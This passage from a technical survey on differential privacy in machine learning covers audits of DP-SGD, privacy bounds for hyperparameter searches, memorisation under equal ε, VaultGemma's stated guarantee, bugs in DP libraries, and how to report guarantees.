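Suppose the auditor does 1,000 runs with Alice and 1,000 without. The attacker misses her 600 times and wrongly reports her 50 times, so the formula gives ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. Because the error rates are only estimates, the auditor replaces each with the top of its confidence interval, 63% and 6.5%, which lowers the result to 1.73, with 95% confidence. The number of runs also limits how large an ε the formula can prove. Even if the attacker made no mistakes in those 2,000 runs, the lower bound on ε would be less than 6.

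Audits can also overstate the leak. Most attacks compute a number for each model, such as its loss on Alice's record, and guess that she was included if the number passes a threshold. Many auditors try several thresholds on the same runs and report the largest bound. Each bound alone is too high at most 5% of the time, but the largest is too high more often. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues recomputed earlier audits in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) and found that bounds not corrected for this selection exceeded the proved ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

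The auditor can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on some of the runs and computing the bound on the rest. Alternatively, the auditor can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the correction lowers the bound in the example from 1.73 to about 1.6.

A low result is harder to interpret, because the true ε is the maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all attacks, and no auditor can try them all. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show how far an audit's result can fall without any change in the proof. They add a filter to DP-SGD that drops the records that rank as most unusual. A record's score may depend on the other records only through the DP model trained so far. If the filter drops a fixed number of records and Alice's is one of them,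 it keeps one other record that it would have dropped if hers were absent. The filtered datasets still differ in a single record, so the proved ε stays the same.

Standard audits plant one mislabelled or out-of-place image in the training data, which is the kind of image such a filter removes. They find an ε of about 0 for the filtered version. Modi and colleagues accept that either the true ε is smaller than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of the leakage. For ordinary DP-SGD, the best audits come within about 30% of the proved ε, under several assumptions about what the attacker can see. The proved ε for a single run is therefore not much larger than the true one, at least on the worst data.

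### A search that nearly reaches its proved limit

Xiang and colleagues first ask whether the private selection theorems, which cover searches with a random number of runs, overstate how much a search leaks. They construct a procedure that looks only at whether the number of records is even or odd, so adding Alice always changes its behaviour. Each run has ε = 1 and gives one of three results, A, B or C, with C scoring best and A worst. The search draws the number of runs from a geometric distribution with mean 1,000 and releases the best result.

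| Result | One run, even | One run, odd | Search, even | Search, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.7% | 72.7% | 0.87% | 0.27% |
| B | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.026% | 0.0013% |
| C | 10.0% | 27.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The search releases B about 19 times as often when the number of records is even, so its true ε is 2.96, compared with the theorem's limit of 3. To release B, the search must get B at least once and never get C. On the even dataset, each run is e times as likely to return B and 1/e times as likely to return C. The formula for the geometric distribution has the chance of a better result, here C, squared in the denominator. The drop in C's probability therefore multiplies the chance of releasing B by nearly e², and the rise in B's probability multiplies it by another e.

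Therefore, no general theorem for this kind of search can give a bound noticeably below 3ε. The worst leak is again rare, since the search releases B only about once in 3,800 attempts on the even dataset, where B is more likely. Result A is much more common and multiplies an observer's odds by only about 3.3. Allowing a small δ doesn't remove the problem, since at δ = 10⁻⁵ the search still has an ε of 2.92, compared with the proved bound of 3.11.

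### Attacks on tuned image models

DP-SGD is a more specific procedure than one that checks for an even number of records, so tuning it might leak less than the theorem allows. Xiang and colleagues audited such a search on three image datasets, which were pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They took an extra record for the clothing data from a fourth dataset, of handwritten digits. Every candidate had its own clipping bound, learning rate and number of steps, but the same ε. The number of runs followed a logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21. Each audit repeated the whole search 2,000 times, so they limited the training sets to 5,000 images. Even so, the experiments took more than 4,000 GPU hours.

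The attacker sees every noisy gradient of the winning run. At each step the attacker measures how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of the extra record's gradient, and guesses that the record was present if the average is high. Xiang and colleagues tried this under three threat models:

- In the practical setting, the training data is ordinary, and the winner is the model with the lowest loss on an ordinary validation set.
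- In the intermediate setting, the attacker also controls the score, and can, for example, make the search prefer whichever model fits the extra record best.
- In the worst case, the attacker controls the score and the training set is empty apart from the extra record.

The table gives the results for an artificial extra record whose gradient has length C and is nonzero in only one coordinate. The ranges cover the different datasets and two versions of the attack.

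| ε of one run | Proved ε of the search | Practical | Attacker controls the score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

In the worst case, every audited value exceeds the ε of one run, so Xiang and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes but counts the privacy loss of only one run is formally wrong. In the practical setting, no audited value reaches the ε of one run, and the value was also clearly below it when the extra record was a natural image. They conclude that tuning with ordinary validation adds little or no leakage in practice.

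The formal conclusion is secure, even though the audit has a weakness. The audit tries various decision rules on the same outputs and keeps the best bound without correcting for the choice. An excess as small as 1.17 over 1 could come partly from that bias. But a simplified version of the worst case can be calculated directly. When every batch contains the whole dataset, an attacker who knows all the other records can reduce a run to a single number, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and whose mean shifts with Alice's record. Suppose the search releases the run with the highest number. If one run has an exact ε of 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, comparing the distributions of the highest number with and without Alice's record gives an ε of about 4.6 for the search. Very high numbers are so rare in one run that δ covers most of them, but with about 21 runs they are about 21 times as likely.

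The practical conclusion has weaker support. The table compares an attack on the search with the *proved* ε of one run, not with the same attack on one run. An attack that gives 2.1 after tuning might have given 2.1 without it, or only 1.5, and in the second case tuning would have added a good deal. The attack is also probably much weaker than the best possible one. Its measurement includes the gradients of the 5,000 other images, which act as extra noise. DP is supposed to hold even against someone who knows those images and can subtract their gradients. An empty training set gives the attacker the same advantage as that subtraction, so it is less artificial than it sounds. However, real attackers usually see only the final model, and few can choose a record's gradient.

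Controlling the score hardly helped the attacker, and at ε = 2 and 4 the measured leakage was lower than with ordinary validation. Xiang and colleagues explain that a score computed from a DP model is post-processing, so its distribution can differ only a little between neighbouring datasets. The attack also measures the winning run, which already reflects the effect of the score, so measuring the score as well adds no information.

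### A tighter bound for tuned DP-SGD

The gap between 4.68 and 6.79 led Xiang and colleagues to look for a better proof. A full description of a procedure's privacy gives, for every false-positive rate a, the lowest false-negative rate f(a) that any attack can achieve. This version of DP is called f-DP, and the curve f is the trade-off function. A single pair (ε, δ) describes the curve only roughly, using straight lines that lie below it and touch it at only a few points. Gaussian DP is the special case in which f is the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with different means.

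Their theorem uses the function

$$\omega(x)=\sum_k k\,\Pr[K=k]\,x^{k-1},$$

where K is the number of runs. If a single run scores below the winner with probability x, then ω(x) is the factor by which the search changes the chance of that winner. The ε of the search is at most

$$\varepsilon_1+\max_{0\le a\le1}\ln\frac{\omega(1-a)}{\omega(f(a))},$$

where ε₁ is the ε of one run at a smaller δ, namely the search's δ divided by the average number of runs. The first term covers the change in how likely one run is to produce the winner, and the second covers the change in how likely the other runs are to lose to it.

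For example, take a run with a Gaussian DP parameter of 1, which has ε = 4.36 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and a geometric K with mean 100. With the full curve, the second term is 3.3. With only the pair (4.36, 10⁻⁵), the same formula gives 7.6. (Xiang and colleagues print 16.5, but for a geometric K this term cannot be more than about twice 4.36.)

The next table compares the new bound with the earlier one for runs at ε = 4 with full batches. The attack column comes from ten million simulated rounds of the simplified game with normal distributions.

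| Distribution of K | Average runs | Simulated attack | New bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 21 | 3.93 | 5.70 | 6.80 |
| Geometric | 100 | 4.32 | 7.40 | 9.30 |
| Geometric | 1,000 | 4.51 | 8.95 | 10.83 |
| Negative binomial, η = 2 | 2,000 | 4.70 | 11.07 | 13.77 |

A search averaging 1,000 runs now has a lower proved ε than a search averaging 100 had before. The theorem also covers distributions of K that the earlier proofs did not. It still requires some chance of stopping after a single run, so the second term is infinite for exactly 20 Gaussian runs.

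The Gaussian curve is exact for full batches, but for randomly drawn batches it is an approximation whose error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Unless the calculation also allows for this error, putting the approximate curve into the formula gives a good estimate of ε rather than a strict guarantee.

The remaining gap between the attack's figure and the proven bound probably depends on the score. Xiang and colleagues prove that the most revealing score never gives two different models the same value, because breaking ties at random only adds uncertainty. If the score is constant, the search is as private as one run. Infinitely many scores have no ties, and some of them leak more than others. In one test at ε = 2, reversing the order of results between 0 and 1 lowered the audited value from 2.21 to 2.01. Nobody knows which score leaks most, so the true ε could lie anywhere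 between the attack's figure and the new bound.

### Tuning on the training data without accounting for it

In all these audits, every trial run was DP and the score did not depend on the sensitive data. The audits therefore provide no evidence of how much leaks when a developer computes the clipping bound from private gradients, or tunes with non-private training, as in Papernot and Steinke's support vector machine example.

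Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) tested unaccounted tuning more directly in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers with DP, choosing the settings for some by searching on the training data itself, without counting the search in ε, and for others by searching on separate data from the same population. If the search leaks, an attacker should identify training images more often when the settings were chosen on the training data. They found no statistically significant difference.

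The attack trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half with a given image in their training data and half without it. For each model, it records ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the image's correct label, and it fits a normal distribution to the values from each half. It then checks which distribution makes the target's confidence more likely. The shadow models have to resemble the target, so the attacker needs good values for the target's hyperparameters.

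Pradhan and colleagues show that keeping the settings secret does little to stop this attack. Their attacker trains shadow models with various settings and keeps the settings whose models produce confidence values distributed like the target's. The resulting attack worked almost as well as one that used the true settings. Choosing the settings that made the shadow models most accurate worked much less well. An attacker can therefore learn something about how a developer trained a model from the released model's predictions. For non-private tuning to leak a person's record this way, the record must also change the chosen settings, which typical records in a large dataset rarely do.

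That makes the null result plausible, but the result covers only part of the risk. At ε = 1, DP training with fixed settings limits an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of images outside the training set to identifying 0.27% of those inside it. A modest increase over such a low rate is hard to detect. The attacker also sees only the model's predictions, so the experiment could not reveal a leak through the noise level in the weights, such as one from a clipping bound computed from private gradients. Finally, a comparison across ordinary images can miss a rare record that determines which of two settings is chosen.

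### Equal ε, unequal memorisation

Tuning can also affect privacy when ε is correct. The accountant's ε is an upper limit, so two models with the same ε may reveal different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, setting the noise each time to reach the same ε. They fixed the clipping bound because changing it within the recommended range made little difference. To exclude useless models, they compared only those that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained model.

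They trained two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,508 emails from the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Llama 2 on made-up author profiles. For the emails, they searched for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a secret, such as a signature with a phone number. The score is the secret's length divided by the prompt's length, so a higher score means stronger memorisation. For the profiles, they asked which genre each author writes in and counted how often the answer included the correct genre.

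At ε = 8, with the profiles expanded fourfold with paraphrases, some settings produced a Llama 2 model that named the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others produced one that had learned little about the genres. The differences between settings grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

A model can leak most of its secrets at ε = 8 without contradicting the proof, because the guarantee protects single records. Each fictional author has 20 question-and-answer pairs, and several may mention the genre. For one author, the genre appears in five pairs, which become 20 records in the fourfold dataset. By the simplest rule for groups, ε = 8 for one record becomes 160 for 20 records, which gives no practical protection. The stated ε also assumes that batches are drawn independently, but Hu and colleagues shuffled the data. Neither point explains why the settings made so much difference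 on the same data.

Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches were all associated with more memorisation, even though the noise was adjusted to keep ε the same. On the emails, a given percentage increase in the learning rate had about four times the effect of the same percentage increase in the batch size. On the profiles, it had just over twice the effect. For a fixed amount of computation, training with large batches and fewer steps led to less memorisation than training with small batches and more steps.

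The usual advice for improving accuracy at a given ε is to use larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates. A developer who follows it may get a better model that has memorised more secrets, even though ε is the same. Hu and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result, but it is only a tendency. In one of their comparisons, the correlation between memorisation and model quality was only −0.05. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't reliably select the one that memorised the most, but it gives the developer no control over memorisation.

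They suggest setting a minimum quality and then choosing among the models that meet it by simple rules. The rules are to choose the lower learning rate, smaller batch or shorter run when two settings differ in only one of these, the larger batch when computation and learning rate are equal, and the lower learning rate when the product of computation and learning rate is equal. In their tests, this procedure consistently selected models that memorised less than the most accurate one. They did not count the privacy loss of their own searches.

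The cause of the differences is still unclear. The true ε of the final model alone may be lower than the accountant's ε, by an amount that depends on the settings. The accountant's ε also does not depend on the learning rate, which had the strongest effect. The differences may also arise because two runs with the same ε at one δ can have different ε at another. In a simulation, runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps all had ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶ but had different ε at every other δ shown.

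Hu and colleagues tested the first explanation by auditing the final models, using their losses on planted text. The audited ε varied between settings, but its correlation with memorisation was only −0.13. It correlated much more strongly with model quality (−0.71). The audit may have been too weak to measure the true ε, or memorisation of these secrets may not depend on it. In either case, a developer could not have used the audited ε to find the settings with the least memorisation.

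## What published models and software libraries account for

Most published ε values cover one training run and leave out the search for its settings. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) re-tested 11 reportedly record-setting methods for training image models with DP. None of the 11 papers counted its hyperparameter search towards the privacy budget. Only two, by De and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, had a separate validation set for tuning. Without one, developers tend to compare settings by test accuracy, and the best of many test scores overstates how well a model will do on new data.

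(The summary table in the same paper marks three methods as accounting for the search, including an earlier one of Bao's own. This contradicts the text, and the marks may stand for something weaker, such as a validation set, though only two of the three had one.)

### What an uncounted search can hide

Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the original experiments for all 11 methods and got results consistent with the papers. Only seven methods fully kept their claimed gains on other datasets or architectures.

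Random variation between training runs can produce a small apparent gain even when a method has no effect. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network on CIFAR-10 500 times at ε = 8, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The best of ten runs will on average beat the typical run by about 1.4 points, which is more than the one-point gain from ScaleNorm, an extra normalisation layer and one of the four methods that did not hold up.

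Picking the best seed is also a privacy problem, because it means releasing the best of m runs with the same settings, and the ε of a single run doesn't cover that.

Counting the search can even change which method looks best. De and colleagues average the gradients of several altered copies of each image before clipping. Tramèr and Boneh feed the network hand-crafted image features instead of raw pixels. Bao and Bindschaedler measured both on CIFAR-10:

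| ε of the run | De and colleagues | Tramèr and Boneh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| 8 | 78.7% | 72.4% |

A private search that averages about 21 runs, each at ε = 4, has a proved total ε of 6.8. A developer with a total budget of about 7 therefore has to compare the methods at ε = 4, where they perform equally well, even though one leads by six points at ε = 8.

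### Hundreds of trials

Panda and colleagues name six papers from 2022 and 2023 as examples of work that reports hundreds of tuning trials but omits their privacy loss from the final guarantee. The six include De and colleagues' paper and several on large image classifiers by Mehta and colleagues and by Berrada and colleagues. Panda and colleagues say such papers assume that tuning leaks nothing, that the best settings are known beforehand, or that settings carry over from similar public data.

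Tuning can leak information about the private data, as Papernot and Steinke showed with a support vector machine. A developer who already knows the best settings doesn't need hundreds of trials. Carrying settings over from public data is safe for privacy, but only if the trials ran on the public data.

Panda and colleagues also write that counting hundreds of trials would destroy the model's accuracy. That is true under plain composition. In the running example with σ = 4, 100 trials raise ε from 1.26 to 15.5. Private selection raises it only to about 2.4 when the number of runs is drawn from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 100. However, private selection requires drawing settings at random from a fixed list, and many of the searches in these papers may not have done that.

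Even the linear scaling rule, which counts its trials, leaves some choices out of its privacy accounting. Panda and colleagues fix the clipping bound, batch size and momentum at the values that worked best in their own experiments. A hospital that adopts the rule later can treat these values as constants because they don't depend on its data, but they do depend on the benchmark data used to find them.

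### When public benchmarks excuse the omission

Researchers usually defend leaving the hyperparameter search out of ε by arguing that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public, so nobody relies on ε to protect the people in them. On this view, ε only describes how much noise a run used, and omitting the search treats all methods alike.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiments themselves. An uncounted search on a public benchmark even helps later users, because a hospital, for example, can adopt the resulting settings without any privacy loss. But the defence doesn't justify every use of the results.

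A hospital that needs to run its own hyperparameter search can't count on reaching the published accuracy. Comparisons between methods also become unfair when one needs more tuning than another, as the DC-SGD experiments showed.

The defence fails when the pretraining data are not public. Mehta and colleagues reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4, starting from a model pretrained on JFT-300M. Panda and colleagues describe JFT as Google's proprietary internal dataset. The privacy guarantee covers ImageNet, which researchers everywhere can use, but not the JFT images.

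### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces). Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and science articles that it used for the largest Gemma 2 model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presents VaultGemma as the example of DP working at production scale.

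The settings came from a scaling law, which predicts the loss of a large training run from the results of many others. The method builds on McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. For each combination of model size and noise level, the VaultGemma team trained seven models with different learning rates, fitted a parabola to their final losses and took its lowest point as the best rate. For each configuration they also did five runs of different lengths and fitted the curve

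$$L=E+\frac{A}{T^{\alpha}},$$

where L is the loss after T steps and E, A and α are fitted constants. From the resulting predictions and their computing budget, they chose 100,000 steps, an expected batch size of 517,989 and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

The number of steps was therefore planned before the final run. The report does not give the clipping bound or the final learning rate. It also does not specify which data the trial runs used, or whether the ε of 2.0 includes those runs. If the trials used only public text from elsewhere, the settings do not depend on the private data and the guarantee holds as stated. If they used the Gemma data, the ε of 2.0 covers only the final run.

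In that case, the trials could have reproduced the training behaviour of a private run while providing almost no privacy. The scaling law uses the ratio of noise to batch size, which determines how noisy the average gradient is. For VaultGemma the ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 in a million. A trial with batches of 1,024 can match this ratio with little compute, but only with a noise multiplier of 0.0012. Alice's gradient, if clipped to length C, would then be more than 800 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction.

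Sander and colleagues' method for tuning image models, which Bao and Bindschaedler recommend for saving computation, has the same property. It uses small batches to predict how large ones will perform, while holding

$$\frac{q^2T}{2\sigma^2}$$

constant. For the same number of steps, the batch size and the noise shrink together. The method makes a search cheaper in computing time, but a developer who runs it on private data can't assume that it is also cheaper in privacy.

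VaultGemma probably leaks very little through its learning rate, because one sequence among billions can hardly change a parabola fitted to average losses. But no published proof bounds the leak.

### What VaultGemma's ε protects

The unit of protection probably affects the people in the training data more than the tuning does. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues included some documents in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. Under the simplest group privacy rule, ε = 2 for one sequence becomes 14 for seven copies, while δ grows from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A long document also spans several sequences, and a person may appear in many documents.

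The guarantee for sequences also doesn't directly apply to documents. The team packed documents into sequences of fixed length, so a sequence can hold several short documents or a piece of a long one. If a program packs documents one after another, removing one document shifts the start of every later sequence. The proof defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one sequence after packing, so it doesn't cover this shift.

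The guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer either. VaultGemma reuses the non-private tokenizer of Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Ponomareva and colleagues list tokenizers and hyperparameter tuning among the components that developers must adjust or account for before claiming a rigorous guarantee.

This ε depends heavily on how batches are sampled. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in each coordinate is smaller than the clipping bound, so much of the privacy comes from how rarely a sequence enters a batch. If the 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering the batch at each step and is used about four times over the whole run. If an observer knew which batches contained a sequence, four uses at this noise level would give ε ≈ 25. The team therefore drew each batch at random, then padded or truncated it to a fixed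 size, and used an accounting method designed for this procedure. Padding took up less than 2% of the batch.

With n again estimated at 12.7 billion sequences, δ is slightly larger than 1/n, and the worst kind of failure it allows would expose 1.4 sequences on average. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise does not fail this way. When the privacy loss exceeds the stated ε, a weaker limit still holds, so the large δ is less alarming than the worst case suggests.

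Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi note in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this result is consistent with the guarantee, but that the test probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorised.

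### Choosing on private synthetic data

Fine-tuning gives developers more chances to look at private data, since they must also decide which parts of a pretrained model to update. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic text with DP and use it to make this choice without reading the private data again. They split the text into training and validation sets, then briefly train each candidate set of layers on the first and score the model on the second. The layer choice is post-processing of the synthetic text, so comparing more candidates does not increase the privacy loss.

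During these trials they perturb the updates on the same scale as the noise in the final DP run, because noise may badly degrade layers that learn well without it. They use the most harmful perturbation of that size instead of a random one. At ε = 5, the method raised a 350-million-parameter language model's average accuracy on four standard text tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%.

Developers could use the same synthetic data to choose the learning rate and the clipping bound. If the synthetic text imitates the private text poorly, they might choose worse settings, which would reduce the model's accuracy but not weaken its privacy guarantee.

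### Counting the search in a benchmark

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* shows how much computation it takes to include even a small search in the privacy guarantee. The paper compares its own model, PrivTab, with two conventional baselines, logistic regression and a small neural network, on 33 tables of data, at six privacy levels and with ten random splits of each table. Each baseline therefore needs 1,980 final training runs, each preceded by a private search for the learning rate. In total, logistic regression took about 400 GPU hours and the neural network about 130.

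PrivTab took 30 GPU seconds. It had already learned from millions of simulated tables how to classify from a noisy summary of a dataset. Nothing remains to tune on the private table, so all of PrivTab's settings are constants.

If the searches used to choose the baselines' other settings included the benchmark tables, those settings depend slightly on the tables. This would favour the baselines, so it doesn't explain PrivTab's lead under moderate and strong privacy.

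The main benchmark leaves preprocessing out of its privacy accounting. For every method, it shifts and scales each column using statistics without added noise. A separate study of five tables includes this step in a total budget of μ = 0.4 in Gaussian DP, or ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To release a column's mean and variance with noise, the developer needs lower and upper bounds on its values.

The study compares two ways to set these bounds. One uses the smallest and largest values in the data, which repeats the mistake of computing a clipping bound from the private records. A single patient aged 103 could move the upper bound for age, and the paper states that this version has no end-to-end guarantee. The other preserves the guarantee by having a language model propose bounds from the public description of each column, without seeing any values. The two methods had similar accuracy on four of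 the five tables.

### A clipping bound tuned by cross-validation

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, treat the images that users submit as the private records. Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, so that it can cope with changes such as bad weather or a worn camera sensor.

Each image takes part in only one update, and later updates are post-processing for that image. The privacy loss over the whole stream is therefore no greater than that of one step, with a Gaussian DP parameter of μ = 2/σ. The factor of 2 is there because neighbouring streams differ in that one image is replaced by another. At σ = 4 this gives μ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

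In their DP versions, Li and colleagues also had to drop the filters that several of the original methods use to skip images on which the model is very uncertain. Such filtering changes the batch size and requires statistics without noise.

They tune the clipping bound by hand with cross-validation. The formula μ = 2/σ assumes a fixed bound, so a search on private images must be accounted for separately. If a developer tries five bounds on the same private stream and then adapts the model once more with the best one, each image takes part in six updates. This raises μ from 0.5 to 0.5 × √6, or 1.22, and ε from 2.0 to about 5.5. The scores used to compare the bounds would raise ε further unless they came from public images. Tuning on public images with artificial noise or blur would avoid these increases.

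| Work | Choice | Basis for the choice | Does the stated ε cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | Learning rate, batch size, steps | Scaling law from many trials | Unclear: data for the trials not stated |
| VaultGemma | Clipping bound | Not stated | Unclear |
| VaultGemma | Tokenizer | Existing non-private tokenizer | No |
| Sha and colleagues | Layers to update | DP synthetic text | Yes |
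| PrivTab study, baselines | Learning rate | Private search | Yes |
| PrivTab study, main benchmark | Shift and scale of columns | Statistics without noise | No |
| PrivTab study, five tables | Bounds on columns | Public descriptions | Nothing to cover |
| Li and colleagues | Clipping bound | Cross-validation by hand | Not by μ = 2/σ alone |

### What a software test can find

Developers rarely write DP-SGD from scratch. The VaultGemma team took the clipping and noise from Google's JAX Privacy library and the privacy accounting from another Google library, and wrote the random sampling themselves. Even if each part is correct, the combination can be wrong, for example when a program shuffles the data but the privacy accounting is for batches drawn at random.

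Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, argue that most privacy violations arise in such combinations rather than in the basic noise mechanisms. They audited 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus (which adds DP to PyTorch), Diffprivlib, Synthcity and SmartNoise SDK, and found 13 violations that affect the theoretical guarantees. The faults ranged from miscalculated sensitivity in data preprocessing to program logic that depended directly on the data.

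Even when an ordinary audit detects a violation, it doesn't show where the fault lies. Cebere and colleagues instead look inside the program with a method they call Re:cord-play:

1. Run the program on a dataset D and record the output of every noise mechanism.
2. Run it on a neighbour D′ with the same random numbers, but replace each mechanism's output with the recorded one.
3. Compare everything else. Any value that the program treats as independent of the data must be identical in both runs.
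4. At each mechanism, compare the inputs from the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the declaration is wrong.

This tests almost exactly the condition in the composition proof, that whenever the earlier DP outputs are the same, every setting must be the same too.

In the earlier batch, adding one record changes the exact median norm from 1 to 2. The test would flag the clipping bound because it differs between the two runs. It would also flag the sensitivity because the clipped sums, 100 and 152, differ by more than the declared maximum of 2. The adaptive method of Andrew and colleagues would pass because it computes the next bound from a noisy fraction that the test holds fixed.

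The method can refute a privacy claim but not prove one, because it checks only certain pairs of datasets. Suppose a program sets its bound by rounding the median norm down to a power of two. On 10,000 norms spread evenly between 1 and 2, adding one record leaves the bound at 1, so the method finds nothing. It detects the fault only if adding one record to the chosen dataset can move the median across a power of two.

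Manual tuning is even harder to detect. A developer may study a plot of private validation losses and then type a learning rate of 0.05 into a configuration file. The program reads 0.05 on both datasets, and the code doesn't record how the developer chose it, so the test treats it as a constant. The test can compare the chosen rates only if the search runs inside the program.

Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics prevent such errors by letting developers combine only approved operations and by tracking the sensitivity automatically. Cebere and colleagues note that adopting these libraries often means rewriting much of an existing system. Formal proof can also help. The PrivTab team verified their sensitivity bound and composition argument in the proof checker Lean 4, but they note that this does not verify the software that runs.

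### Reporting a guarantee

A statement that a product "uses DP" leaves most of these questions unanswered. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) mentions that Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses DP to improve its suggestions. To judge the guarantee, a user would also need to know the value of ε, whether the guarantee protects a person or a single phrase, and how the developers chose the clipping bound.

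Ponomareva and colleagues want developers to state the unit of protection and what counts as a neighbouring dataset. The choice of neighbouring dataset can double the reported ε. Li and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours if one record is replaced with another, while VaultGemma's accounting replaces a record with an empty one, which is comparable to removing it. Apart from the difference in δ, an ε of 2 therefore means a stronger guarantee in Li and colleagues' system than in VaultGemma.

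The advice to give two values of ε is easy to follow if the search was private. In the running example, a developer could report ε = 1.26 for the final run and ε = 2.1 for a private search averaging 20 runs, both at δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing one training record. Only the second figure covers the released model. The developer should also state whether the guarantee protects validation records, and name any step that used the data without noise. A developer who tuned without DP has no second figure, and should say that the first does not cover the search.

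Good scientific reporting can weaken the privacy guarantee. Bao and Bindschaedler propose a checklist for research papers that includes releasing code, reporting several runs and accounting for the hyperparameter search. These practices are harmless on a public benchmark, but publishing the average accuracy of three runs on private data reveals something about all three. In the running example, the ε that covers them is 2.2 instead of 1.26.

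The random seed needs the same care. Researchers often publish it so that others can reproduce a result exactly. Bao and Bindschaedler warn that DP depends on the seed being truly random, because the seed determines the noise. Anyone who has the seed and the code can regenerate that noise and test whether training with Alice's record produces the released model.
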